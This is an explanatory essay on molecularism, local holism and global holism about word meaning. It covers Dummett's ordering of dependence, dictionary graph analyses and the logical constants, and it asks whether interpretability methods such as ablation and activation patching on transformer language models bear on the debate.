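# Molecularism and local holism about meaning, and the evidence from modular structure in language models

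## Atomism, molecularism and holism, and the parts of a language model

Molecularism is the view in the philosophy of language that the meaning of a word depends on a limited set of other meanings or inferences. It lies between atomism and global holism. Atomists hold that a word can have its meaning whatever other words mean, or even if there are no other words. Global holists hold that the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of all the others in the language. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, the philosopher Ned Block places the dispute in what he calls the metaphysical sense of semantics, which concerns what it is about a person that makes her words mean what they do. Linguists who study how word meanings combine into sentence meanings are working on a separate subject and can largely ignore holism.

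The debate developed around examples from ordinary English and scientific theories. Large language models add another kind of case. They use words competently although nobody wrote definitions into them, and researchers can inspect their internal parts, switch some off and measure what changes.

### What each view counts

Someone who knows the word "kill" will accept many inferences from "Brutus killed Caesar", such as that Caesar died, that Brutus caused something to happen, and that Caesar never attended the Senate again.

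An atomist counts none of these connections as part of the word's meaning. On the usual atomist account, "kill" means what it does because of a relation, typically a causal one, between the word and killings. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, calls such relations "outward" and relations between expressions "inward". Block reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor took atomism far enough to allow for a mind with only one belief.

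A molecularist holds that only a few of a word's connections to other words determine its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) uses the example of "kill", which is connected to "cause" and "die". Block's examples are "bachelor", which a molecularist might explain as "man who has never married", and "and", which she might explain by the rules that one can infer p from "p and q", and "p and q" from p together with q. On this view, two people who agree on the few connections that matter for "kill" can disagree about all of Roman history and still mean the same thing by the word.

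A global holist counts everything, including the remark about the Senate. One reason is that connections form chains. In the encyclopedia's example, "squirrel" has an inferential link to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", and similar steps can connect any two words. There are direct links too, since a speaker who calls something a squirrel will deny that it is a building. But the chain makes "Australia" part of the meaning of "squirrel" only if every link counts toward meaning. A molecularist can include "animal" in the meaning of "squirrel" and exclude "koala", because a person who has never heard of koalas may know perfectly well what an animal is.

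Some words seem to depend on one another for their meanings. Block points out that students learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" together, along with ways of solving problems. Nobody learns them from definitions in terms she already understands, because there are no such definitions. Block uses the case to motivate holism, but it fits local holism equally well. Local holism is the view that meanings depend on one another within a cluster but not on meanings outside it. A graded local holism holds instead that the dependence is strong within clusters and weak outside them.

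### From some inferences to all of them

Most of the argument depends on the notion of an inferential role, which is the pattern of inferences into and out of sentences that contain an expression. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* illustrates it with "brother". A speaker who understands the word will infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Only sentences can be premises and conclusions, so the role of a single word is its consistent contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it. On some theories this role is the word's meaning. Defenders of such theories disagree over whether the role consists of the inferences that speakers are disposed to make or those they ought to make. They also disagree over whether it includes perception and action, such as saying "red" at the sight of something red,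 or only moves from words to words.

The standard argument for global holism has two premises:

1. Some of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, all of them are.

It follows that all of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Atomists deny premise 1, while molecularists accept it and deny premise 2.

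Premise 1 is intuitively plausible. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet someone who knows both expressions may accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. If meaning were only reference, it would be hard to explain how the two expressions differ for her. Their different roles in her reasoning offer an explanation. Words like "unless" and "of" also pose a problem for the atomist, because a speaker cannot apply them individually to things in the world, as she applies "cat" to cats.

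Premise 2 looks less plausible at first. Its defenders challenge the molecularist to say what distinguishes a constitutive inference, which helps to fix what an expression means, from one that merely reflects belief about the world. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" looks constitutive, while the inference from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment" does not. But W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled way to separate the two kinds of inference, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore based their case against molecularism on that attack. Michael Dummett, the most prominent molecularist, had his own reasons for thinking that the dependence must stop somewhere.

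The same line separates a change of meaning from a change of belief. If I learn that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo (the Stanford encyclopedia's example), I gain a belief about elephants, but hardly anyone would say that I now mean something different by "elephant". If I start to use the word for any large grey object, I have changed what I mean. A molecularist can explain this contrast if she can say which inferences are constitutive of meaning. The meaning changes when one of those inferences changes, and otherwise only belief changes.

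If every inference contributes to meaning, each new belief changes the meanings of all of a speaker's words, and two people whose beliefs differ at all mean different things by every word they use. Critics conclude that nobody could change her mind, because a sentence such as Block's example, "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon", would change meaning when she stopped accepting it.

Language models seem at first to support holism. An older system such as Word2vec represents each word as a point in a space of many dimensions. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as capturing a word's meaning by its nearness to other words, not by any relation to the world. For this reason, Grindrod and Porter (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, read the approach behind today's models as holistic. They built two small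 models to separate forms of instability, and argue that the form relevant to communication allows useful changes of meaning without the problems that critics of holism predict. Their argument concerns relations among words, but a modern language model also has working parts, and one can test whether the effects of those parts are local or global.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The network then passes one vector for each position in the text through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3 had 96.

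*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. In each layer, blocks take the stream as input, compute something from it and add the result back. The stream does no computing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit makes a token more probable.

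A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. In the phrase "Nobel Peace", for example, a head can copy information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where later parts of the model can use both words to predict "Prize". The heads in a layer run independently and in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP block works on each position separately. Its units are neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

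The choice of unit matters for any claim about structure. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models that are small by current standards. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Another unit is the feature, a direction or other pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that researchers interpret as standing for something, such as a particular city or the fact that the text is in French. Features are not components of the network's architecture. Researchers look for them partly because many signals must share the same dimensions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. A single neuron or dimension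 may therefore have no clear interpretation even where some combination of them does.

A circuit is a small part of the network's computation that researchers identify as causally responsible for a behaviour. The important claim is that the part is small, since the network has so many possible paths of influence. Every block adds to a common stream, so the output of any component can affect any component in a later layer. As with the chain from "squirrel" to "Australia", a path exists between almost any two parts, but its existence is little evidence that it matters. Researchers intervene on the network to find out which paths do.

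### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network's activity to see what changes in its output. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over many texts, which is a little more principled, since zero has no special significance inside a network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To do so, the model must process an English sentence, a particular landmark and a statement about location. Ablating a part may spoil the answer because the part matters to any one of these, and the ablation alone doesn't show which.

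Activation patching is more selective. The researcher copies activity from one run of the model into another. She runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. Then she runs "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the Louvre run, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every part of interest shows where the landmark's identity affects the output. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the method to OLMo-2-13B, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a linguist or an actor sees a student. In early layers, the patch changes the output when applied at the noun's position, and in late layers when applied at the final token, where the model produces its answer.

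The contrast between the two prompts determines what patching can find. If the second prompt were the Colosseum sentence in Italian, patching would pick out the parts that track the language. If one prompt asked for the city and the other for the country, it would pick out the parts that select which fact to recall. Patching doesn't detect parts that do the same thing in both runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts are about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries, and patching finds the parts that distinguish the two people but misses those that deal with political leaders in general. A narrow contrast can therefore make a mechanism look more local than it is.

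The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not shows which parts suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which parts are necessary for it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, a head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, so a researcher who tested only for sufficiency would miss the head it depends on. Path patching, a refinement of this method, confines the change to the route between two components, which shows whether one affects the other directly or through something in between.

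Patching requires a separate run of the model for each part, which is expensive when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution estimates the effects from gradients instead. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the basic version, attribution patching, needs only two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, whatever the number of parts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out the mathematics. Let M be the quantity of interest, say the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Let a be a part's activation in the Colosseum run and a + δ its activation in the Louvre run. Patching measures the true effect,

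M(a + δ) − M(a),

while attribution multiplies the slope of M at a by the change δ. With invented numbers, suppose that M = a² − 5, that a = 1 and that δ = 2. The patch moves M from −4 to 4, a true effect of 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true figure. The estimate treats a curve as a straight line. Here the curve bends upwards and the estimate is too low; where it bends downwards the estimate is too high.

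The errors in real networks are large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the two methods on connections between components and finds only a weak relation (R² = 0.27), with attribution overstating effects roughly twofold. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and much less to the part under study. They add a term for the curvature, which supplies exactly the missing 4 in the invented example. A version that applies the correction in several steps cuts the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit that rests on uncorrected attribution therefore deserves less trust than one confirmed by patching.

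All three methods support causal claims about roughly how much difference a part of the network makes to a particular output on particular prompts. But molecularists and holists disagree about which connections between words fix what the words mean. Suppose researchers found that a model processes "kill", "die" and "cause" with a common set of parts that matter very little when it processes "squirrel". One might take this as a sign that the first three meanings depend on one another and hardly at all on the fourth, or merely as a fact about how training arranged one program. The question is whether structure inside a model bears on how many other words a word's meaning depends on.

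## Dummett's molecularism and the ordering of dependence

Michael Dummett took the idea that meaning is use from Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that, on this view, knowing what a word means is being able to use it correctly. But people do things with language mostly by uttering whole sentences. Someone who says "That plate is fragile" has said something true or false, whereas someone who utters only "fragile" has usually said nothing. Dummett (1991), in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, therefore treats the sentence as the basic unit, the smallest whose correctness does not depend on what else the speaker says. He calls his view "compositional", but the name that stuck is "molecularity", which Tennant (1987) uses in *Holism, molecularity and truth*.

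Molecularists and holists agree that the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their order, but they disagree about what else a hearer must know to understand it. Dummett compares the holist's picture to a game of dominoes. To know what a domino is worth, a player must know how many dots it has and the rules of the game, which are the same for every domino. Likewise, the holist thinks a hearer must know the entire language to understand any one sentence. Dummett thinks that sentences are more like words in a simple cipher, where a reader can decode a word by knowing just the symbols in it.

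Dummett gives sentences priority over words without requiring a speaker to understand every sentence that contains a word in order to understand the word. He divides those sentences into two kinds. To understand "fragile" is to understand simple sentences such as "That plate is fragile". Understanding "I'm afraid that I forgot that it was fragile" depends on understanding the word but is not part of understanding it, so a child who cannot follow the longer sentence may still know what "fragile" means. A holist cannot make this distinction, because on her view a speaker who understands any sentence must be able to understand all the others.

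Dummett accepts Wittgenstein's remark that to understand a sentence is to understand a language, but he reads it modestly. Nobody could understand one sentence and no others. Someone who understands "That cow is lying down" will also understand "This cow is standing up" and "That horse is lying down". But she need only know a fragment of English. She could not express very much in it, but it could in principle have been a whole language.

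### Dependence in one direction

In Dummett's terminology, one expression depends on another when nobody can understand the first without understanding the second. In his example, one must first know what a vindictive act is to understand what it means to call a person vindictive. His central claim is that this kind of dependence runs in one direction.

Dummett allows for exceptions, since speakers may have to learn some small groups of words together. He gives as plausible examples the general colour words ("red", "green", "blue", "brown"), the pair "male" and "female", and the trio "father of", "mother of" and "child of". He calls such a group a range and treats it as a single item in the ordering, so the words in a range may depend on each other and on words in lower ranges, but never on words in higher ones. Dummett is therefore a local holist within a range. Hansen, in *Holism, Molecularism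 and the Surveyability of Content*, counts Dummett's official view as a species of holism, though he prefers a more restricted one.

Dummett sees that a holist could exploit this concession by declaring that all the words of a language form a single range. He replies that words can belong to the same range only if they can always replace one another without turning sense into nonsense. "Red" and "green" pass this test, while "red" and "mother of" fail it. The test keeps ranges small, but it also seems to exclude some of the most convincing clusters. Block's physics students learn "force" and "kinetic energy" together, yet the pair fails the test because an engine can exert a force on a cart but not a kinetic energy. Dummett treats such cases separately. He finds it credible that a scientific theory about unobservable things functions as a single unit, whose statements observation can only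 confirm or refute together, but he denies that the rest of the language functions this way.

### Components and prerequisite sets

We can make the claim more exact with a dependence graph, which has an arrow from each expression to every expression whose meaning it requires. An expression's prerequisite set contains all the other expressions reachable from it by following one or more arrows. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of expressions in which every expression is reachable from every other. An expression that lies on no cycle is a component by itself.

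Suppose, with Dummett, that "male" and "female" depend on each other, as do "mother", "father" and "child", and "red", "green" and "blue". Suppose also that "mother" requires "female", "father" requires "male", "grandmother" requires "mother", and "crimson" requires "red". These ten words then form five components, the largest of which have three members. The prerequisite set of "crimson" has three members ("red", "green" and "blue"), and that of "grandmother" has five.

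Shrinking each component to a single point removes the cycles. "Grandmother" then stands above the family words, which stand above "male" and "female", and "crimson" stands above the colour words. This works for any graph. If a cycle still ran from component A to component B and back, one could get from any word in A to any word in B and back, so A and B would have been one component from the start.

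A hierarchy of ranges is therefore easy to obtain. If every word of English depended on every other, the whole language would collapse to a single point, which is trivially ordered. Pataut (2008), in *Holisme, anatomicité et hiérarchie*, holds that Dummett's objection to holism concerns its lack of structure more than the number of sentences involved. He proposes that the meaning of a sentence may depend on other sentences that share its words only if they are no more logically complex than it is. This rules out some kinds of dependence, but "That is a squirrel" and "That is an animal" are equally simple, so each may still depend on the other. Since the rule allows a vast number of simple sentences to depend on one another in this way, molecularism also needs a claim about size.

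The example shows why two sizes matter. Suppose a holist thinks that the belief that male cardinals are crimson contributes to the meaning of "male", so she adds an arrow from "male" to "crimson". She then adds another from "blue" to "grandmother", because her grandmother always wears blue. The table gives the number of words in each prerequisite set.

| Words | Original graph | "Male" → "crimson" added | "Blue" → "grandmother" added too |
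|---|---|---|---|
| "male", "female" | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| "mother", "father", "child" | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| "grandmother" | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| "red", "green", "blue" | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| "crimson" | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Number of components | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Size of largest component | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The arrow from "male" to "crimson" leaves every component unchanged, but "grandmother" now requires all nine other words. A word's prerequisite set can therefore be large even when every component is small. If the set is small, the word's component must be small too, because the prerequisites include the rest of the component. Molecularism is therefore best stated as the claim that most words' prerequisite sets contain only a small part of the vocabulary. The sizes of the components show how much of the dependence is mutual. Dummett gives no numbers and speaks only of a restricted range of sentences.

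The graph also simplifies Dummett's view, because an arrow can point only to a particular word. Someone who understands "That cow is lying down" presumably needs to know some other word for an animal, but it need not be "horse".

A bigger difficulty is deciding which arrows to draw. Dummett says that to have the everyday concept of distance, a speaker must know that many objects are rigid, that people and animals move at roughly constant speeds, and some elementary geometry. If we draw an arrow for each of these, and more arrows for the words involved, the prerequisite set of "distance" soon includes almost the whole language. Dummett replies that a theory of meaning need not include in a word's meaning everything we would intuitively require for a complete understanding of it. The theory has to explain mastery of the language as a whole, and it may divide the necessary knowledge among the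 words in any way that does this.

The reply stops the argument from leading to holism, but it makes molecularism harder to test. Listing what speakers must know before we credit them with a word cannot refute the view, because a theorist may assign some of that knowledge elsewhere, and showing how little they must know likewise cannot establish it. Dummett accepts that only a successful theory of the kind he describes would decisively refute holism.

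### The graphs of dictionaries

Nobody has drawn the dependence graph of English, but a dictionary is a rough substitute because it links each word to the words in its definition. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) analyses four English dictionaries as graphs. Its arrows run from the defining word to the word it defines, opposite to the direction used above, but reversing every arrow does not change the components.

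They first removed every word that appears in no definition, then every word that appeared only in the definitions of words already removed, and so on until they could remove no more. They call what remains the kernel. It contains every cycle in the dictionary, and its words can define all the others. Most of the kernel belongs to the core, a large strongly connected component whose definitions use no words from outside it. The rest consists of many small components called satellites.

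They also looked for the smallest set of words that someone would need to know to learn all the rest from definitions. Such a set must include at least one word from every cycle, because otherwise the reader would go round that cycle without reaching a word she knew. These minimal grounding sets are hard to compute, and for the two larger dictionaries the results are only close to the minimum.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Core | Minimal grounding set |
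|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 2,009 (8%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 1,786 (6%) | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 7,977 (9%) | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 6,392 (8%) | 1,094 |

About nine words in ten lie outside the kernel. None of them is on a cycle, so each is a component by itself, much as Dummett would expect. The core, by contrast, contains thousands of words, most of which could not replace one another in a sentence. In two of the dictionaries it is a single component. In the other two, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found a few small components alongside the main one, which they attributed to how they had prepared the data. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) reports a single-component core in every full dictionary analysed by that time. Where the core is a single component, every word in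 the dictionary has the entire core among its prerequisites, because anyone who keeps looking up the words in a definition will end up there. On a literal reading, even "squirrel" would have thousands of prerequisites, far fewer than a global holist expects but far more than Dummett's examples suggest.

There are good reasons not to read the graphs literally. One is that a dictionary's format guarantees cycles. If every word has a definition and the number of words is finite, a reader who keeps looking up words must eventually return to one she has already looked up. This would happen even if no two meanings depended on each other.

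Another is that people do not learn all their words from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume that people learn some words by perceiving and sorting things, as a child learns "red" from red objects. Suppose a speaker had learned the 373 words in a minimal grounding set of the Cambridge dictionary without help from their definitions. The arrows that represent those definitions would then reflect nothing she needed to know. Without those arrows, the graph has no cycles, and the core of 2,009 words no longer shows any mutual dependence. The dictionary also has a vast number of minimal grounding sets, so it does not determine which words to treat this way.

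The graphs also contain the wrong arrows. A lexicographer might define "red" as the colour of blood and never mention green, whereas on Dummett's view "red" may well depend on "green" and surely does not depend on "blood". The researchers used only the most common meaning of each word for each part of speech, so a definition that mentions a river bank would produce a link to the bank that lends money. They also ignored word order and grammatical words such as "if" and "is". The size of the core varies from 1,786 to 7,977 words depending on the dictionary, although all four dictionaries describe the same language. The editors of the Longman and Cambridge dictionaries wrote for learners and tried to use only 2,000 words in their definitions, which probably explains why their kernels are only slightly larger than that.

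Still, the graphs are somewhat related to how people acquire words. Core words are on average more common than satellite words, and people learn them younger. The same is true of satellite words compared with words outside the kernel. But the differences are modest, and controlling for word frequency considerably shrinks the differences in age.

### "And", "or" and "if"

Logical constants, such as "and", "or", "if" and "not", are the best case for small clusters, because we can state rules for their use that mention little else. An introduction rule lets us infer a sentence whose main connective is the constant, and an elimination rule lets us infer something from such a sentence. For "or", the introduction rules let us infer "A or B" from A alone or from B alone. The elimination rule lets us infer C from "A or B" if C follows from A and also from B. None of these rules mentions "and" or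 "if", and Dummett holds that one can understand "A or B" without understanding "A and B" or "If A, then B".

But not every pair of rules is acceptable. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with an introduction rule like that for "or" and an elimination rule like that for "and". The rules allow us to infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone who adopts "tonk" can therefore infer "Snow is white tonk pigs fly" from "Snow is white", and then infer "Pigs fly".

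Dummett argues that the two rules for "tonk" are not in harmony, meaning that the consequences speakers draw from a sentence do not match the grounds on which they accept it. He tests for harmony by examining what he calls local peaks, where someone introduces a constant and immediately eliminates it. If the rules are in harmony, one can always level the peak by deriving the conclusion more directly. Someone who infers "A and B" from the premises A and B, and then infers A, could have stopped at the premise A. Someone who infers "A or B" from A, and then C from "A or B", must already have had an argument from A to C and could have used it instead. With "tonk", one cannot derive "Pigs fly" from "Snow is white" without the peak.

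Harmony matters for the ordering of dependence because it prevents old words from coming to depend on new ones. Dummett also explains harmony through the logician's notion of a conservative extension. Adding a word to a language is conservative if it does not let speakers establish any sentence in the old vocabulary that they could not establish before. If the addition is not conservative, either the old sentences have changed their meanings or their earlier use had not fully determined those meanings. In the dependence graph, the old words would then acquire arrows to the new one. A conservative addition leaves the old words as they were, even if the new word depends on them.

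A related property is separability, which a system of rules has if every inference valid in it can be proved using only the rules for the constants that appear in that inference. Intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, is separable in its standard form, but classical logic in the same format is not. The formula ((A → B) → A) → A, known as Peirce's law, is classically valid and contains no constant except "if", yet the usual introduction and elimination rules for "if" are not enough to prove it. The proof also needs a rule for "not". Someone who takes the inferential role of the classical "if" to be its meaning might conclude that "if" depends on "not". But classical logic is separable in a different format, the sequent calculus with several conclusions, so even here the size of a cluster can depend on how logicians write the rules.

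Levelling peaks also does not guarantee that an addition is conservative. Dummett describes a logic in which the rules for every constant are in harmony, but adding "or" with its usual rules makes new inferences possible in the old vocabulary. Whether adding a constant is conservative therefore depends partly on what else is in the language. He adds that the test of conservative extension makes sense only for a language that already has some logical constants. In a community that never reasoned deductively, people might count as true only what somebody had observed. Once they begin to reason, they must also count as true some things that they would have observed if they had looked. To that extent, ordinary statements depend on the practice of deduction as a whole.

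Dummett also does not require each constant to be explained independently of the others. One could introduce "not" with separate rules for different kinds of sentence, including a rule that "not (A or B)" follows from "not A" and "not B" together. Nobody could then fully understand "not" without understanding "or". Dummett accepts such rules and does not even require an ordering among the constants. He requires only that the conclusion of every introduction rule be more complex than its premises, so the ordering is among sentences rather than words. The rules for two constants might each mention the other, creating a cycle in a graph of dependence between words, but every application of the rules would still build a complex sentence from simpler ones. A cycle in a dependence graph therefore does not by itself show that an explanation of meaning is circular.

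It is unclear how far this model extends beyond logic. Dummett has doubts even about "if". People do not normally establish that a kettle will boil dry if it stays on the heat for too long by assuming that it stays on the heat and deducing that it boils dry. For "fragile", he concedes that there is no comparably simple way to identify the sentences a speaker must understand to understand the word. Pataut observes that a molecularist about the logical constants can still accept or reject molecularism about other words, including words for natural kinds. For a word like "squirrel", a molecularist needs some other way of deciding which inferences matter.

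## Dummett's arguments from learning, manifestation and deduction

Dummett argues that there must be some limit on which inferences matter to a word's meaning, because without one nobody could learn a language, show that she understood it, or gain knowledge by reasoning in it. He gives no rule for picking out the inferences that matter for a word like "squirrel". Tennant finds that Dummett's understanding of holism shifts, usually to suit his reason for rejecting it. One of his arguments may therefore refute one form of holism but not another, or refute holism without establishing molecularism.

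### Learning

Dummett gave the argument from learning in his 1973 book on the logician Gottlob Frege and returned to it in 1976 and 1991. It runs as follows:

1. People learn a language in stages, and at the early stages they have mastered some expressions but not others.
2. If global holism is true, nobody masters any expression before she has mastered the whole language.
3. So global holism is false.

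Dummett needs premise 1 to be stronger than the observation that two-year-olds can say "milk" and "dog" but not "mortgage". In *Dummett and Revisionism*, Wright takes the essence of the molecular view to be that each stage of learning brings competences that are complete at that stage and continue unchanged into later ones. On this reading, a child who has mastered "dog" has finished learning what the word means, and whatever she later discovers about wolves and pedigrees only adds to her knowledge of dogs. A holist can agree that she has made progress but deny that her understanding of the word is complete.

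Premise 2 depends on what counts as the whole language. Wright asks how much of the theory of complex numbers is part of English, and what proportion of the words in the Oxford English Dictionary a speaker must know. If a speaker must know all of it, no adult understands a single English sentence. Gaifman (1996) defends a milder version of holism in *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, a critique of Dummett. In Gaifman's account, the network of words belongs to a community, and no single speaker masters all of it. To understand a word, a speaker needs an adequate piece of the network, and no precise rule determines how large that piece must be.

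A stricter holist can reply that the child has mastered a complete language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the suggestion that there are no languages to learn, only a series of changing idiolects (an idiolect is one person's language). On this view, the two-year-old knows all of her small idiolect, and next week she will know all of a different one. She never knows only part of a language, so premise 1 is false.

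This makes it hard to see how anyone teaches her. Suppose she calls a horse a cow and her father says, "That's not a cow." Their beliefs about cows differ, so he means something different by the word and hasn't denied what she said. If she accepts the correction anyway, she replaces her old language rather than adding to it.

Holists usually answer that meanings need only be similar. The encyclopedia's example is a married couple who share most of their beliefs about cats and therefore mean nearly the same by "cat". A toddler and her father share far fewer beliefs, so the answer is weakest for a child learning the language. A holist could reply that the two understand each other because they agree on the few things that matter for telling cows from horses, but would then be giving some inferences more weight than others.

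The holist might instead allow different patterns of belief to produce the same meaning. Every vote in an election counts toward the result, but two quite different sets of votes can elect the same candidate. Similarly, what a speaker means by "cow" might be a function of all her beliefs, and yet a father and daughter with different beliefs might mean the same by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* points out that the worries about learning and communication are then much less pressing. But this is hardly the view Dummett attacked. If a child can mean what her father means by "cow" without sharing his other beliefs, it is no longer clear why she would have to master the rest of his language first.

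A more natural reply is that understanding comes in degrees. Premise 2 treats mastery as all or nothing, but a child might partly grasp "cow", "horse" and "animal" and improve on all three together. Adults are often in this position too. Gaifman mentions someone who accepts that wombats are marsupials but has only vague ideas about either. This reply poses much less of a problem for communication, because father and daughter speak the same language, though he knows more of it, and when he says "That's not a cow", he denies exactly what she said.

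It is hard to say what a child who partly understands "cow" already knows. If we can list it (cows are large, they moo, that one over there is a cow), the list looks much like the limited competence Dummett has in mind. The two sides then disagree about whether anything on the list stays fixed as she learns more.

Pinto (2001), in *The Justification of Deduction*, uses Tennant's account of language learning to bring out this disagreement. The learner first guesses what whole sentences mean from the situations in which people utter them, and guesses how those sentences divide into words. As she collects more sentences, she comes to attach definite meanings to the words they share. She then uses those meanings to understand new sentences. A molecularist thinks that she can eventually rely on this method, whereas a moderate holist thinks that new sentences will keep forcing her to revise what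 she took the words to mean. One of Pinto's examples is "funny", which people came to use for someone odd. A molecularist would presumably say that the word acquired a second meaning and kept the first, so the example does little to decide between the two views.

### Whether holism makes learning easier

Jönsson (2014), in *Semantic Holism and Language Learning*, argues that Dummett reverses the relation between holism and learning. Jönsson models a language as some expressions and an interpretation function that assigns them meanings. Learning is a sequence of such languages, which includes the language the learner is trying to acquire if learning succeeds. Holism restricts which languages can appear in the sequence.

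Jönsson argues that the holism behind Dummett's argument has three separate components, which cause the problem only in combination. A holist could hold, for instance, that the meanings of expressions vary together without holding that any particular number of expressions must be meaningful at once. He also argues that even Dummett's strong form of holism is compatible with one natural way of understanding gradual learning. In 2002, Dresner had used algebraic logic to give a different account of how holism and learning fit together.

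Jönsson makes the more surprising claim that every form of holism helps the learner, because it reduces the number of hypotheses she has to consider. One form, which he calls zero-sum holism, treats expressions as competing for a fixed stock of meanings. Suppose a child must match the words "red", "green" and "blue" to three colours. With no restriction, each word could mean any of the colours, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses. If the words must cover all three colours, no two can mean the same, and only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 hypotheses remain. Once the child knows what "red" means, nine hypotheses remain without the restriction and two with it. Once she also knows what "green" means, "blue" could still mean any of the three colours without the restriction, but only one with it.

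Children may do something similar. Some psychologists think that a child who knows the word "cup" and sees a cup and a whisk will assume that a new word names the whisk. Jönsson counts this assumption, known as mutual exclusivity, as a form of holism.

To benefit, the child must know the restriction, or at least be disposed to follow it. Jönsson measures the maximum time learning could take, so he describes the benefit as protection against the worst case. The example also needs only three words, and a local holist about colour words can claim the same benefit without connecting "red" to "squirrel".

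The stronger the holism, the more communication suffers. A child who is wrong about one of the three colour words must be wrong about at least two. If no two languages could differ over one word without differing over all of them, she would disagree with her teacher about every word until she had them all right. She might need only a few hypotheses to get there, but until then she would misunderstand everything her teacher said. Jönsson is also concerned mainly with how assignments of meaning depend on one another. Dummett's premise 2 is about what a speaker has to know, and Jönsson discusses such claims only briefly.

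If early competences are complete, as Wright's reading of premise 1 requires, the argument limits how many other words a word can depend on. A child who has completely mastered 300 words cannot need any other word to understand them, so each has at most 299 prerequisites. The argument sets no such limit for a word that people learn at forty. It also doesn't establish which words depend on which, since a child may learn "cow" before "horse" although neither depends on the other. Comparing children could reveal more, because if one child completely mastered the colour words before any family words, and another did the reverse, neither group could depend on the other. But if early competences keep changing, the argument shows only that people understand words partially before they understand them fully, which a holist can accept.

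### Manifestation

Dummett's second argument starts from the premise that a speaker must be able to manifest her knowledge of a word's meaning in her use of it, because otherwise nobody would be justified in crediting her with that knowledge. She can only ever manifest a limited practical ability, such as (roughly) the ability to apply "red" to red things and not to others, or, for "prime number", the ability to work out whether a given number has smaller divisors other than 1. Dummett infers that knowledge of meaning must also come in limited pieces. Weiss (2002), in *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, describes the issue as whether to ascribe this knowledge to speakers "en bloc" or in "small chunks".

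Dummett uses the same starting point in a better-known argument against realism, the view that a statement may be true even if nobody could ever find out. An example is the statement that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody can check all the numbers, so nobody can manifest a grasp of what would make the statement true apart from any possible proof. Dummett concludes that we are not entitled to assume the statement is either true or false unless we have a way of deciding it.

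The argument against realism is about what kind of truth speakers can understand, while the argument against holism is about how much of the language they must understand at once. One can accept either without the other. For example, someone who identifies a sentence's meaning with the method of verifying it may well reject realism, but if she also agrees with Quine that experience tests statements only in large groups, she will end up a holist.

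The argument against realism also shows how loosely Dummett must interpret "can manifest". Gaifman gives the example of the statement that 2^(2^100) + 1 is prime. Intuitionists, whose logic Dummett favours, regard it as definitely true or false because a finite procedure would decide it. But the procedure could take more written symbols than there are elementary particles, so speakers can manifest the ability to decide the statement only in principle. A holist might ask to interpret the phrase just as loosely, since a speaker with unlimited time could in principle manifest her knowledge of the entire language.

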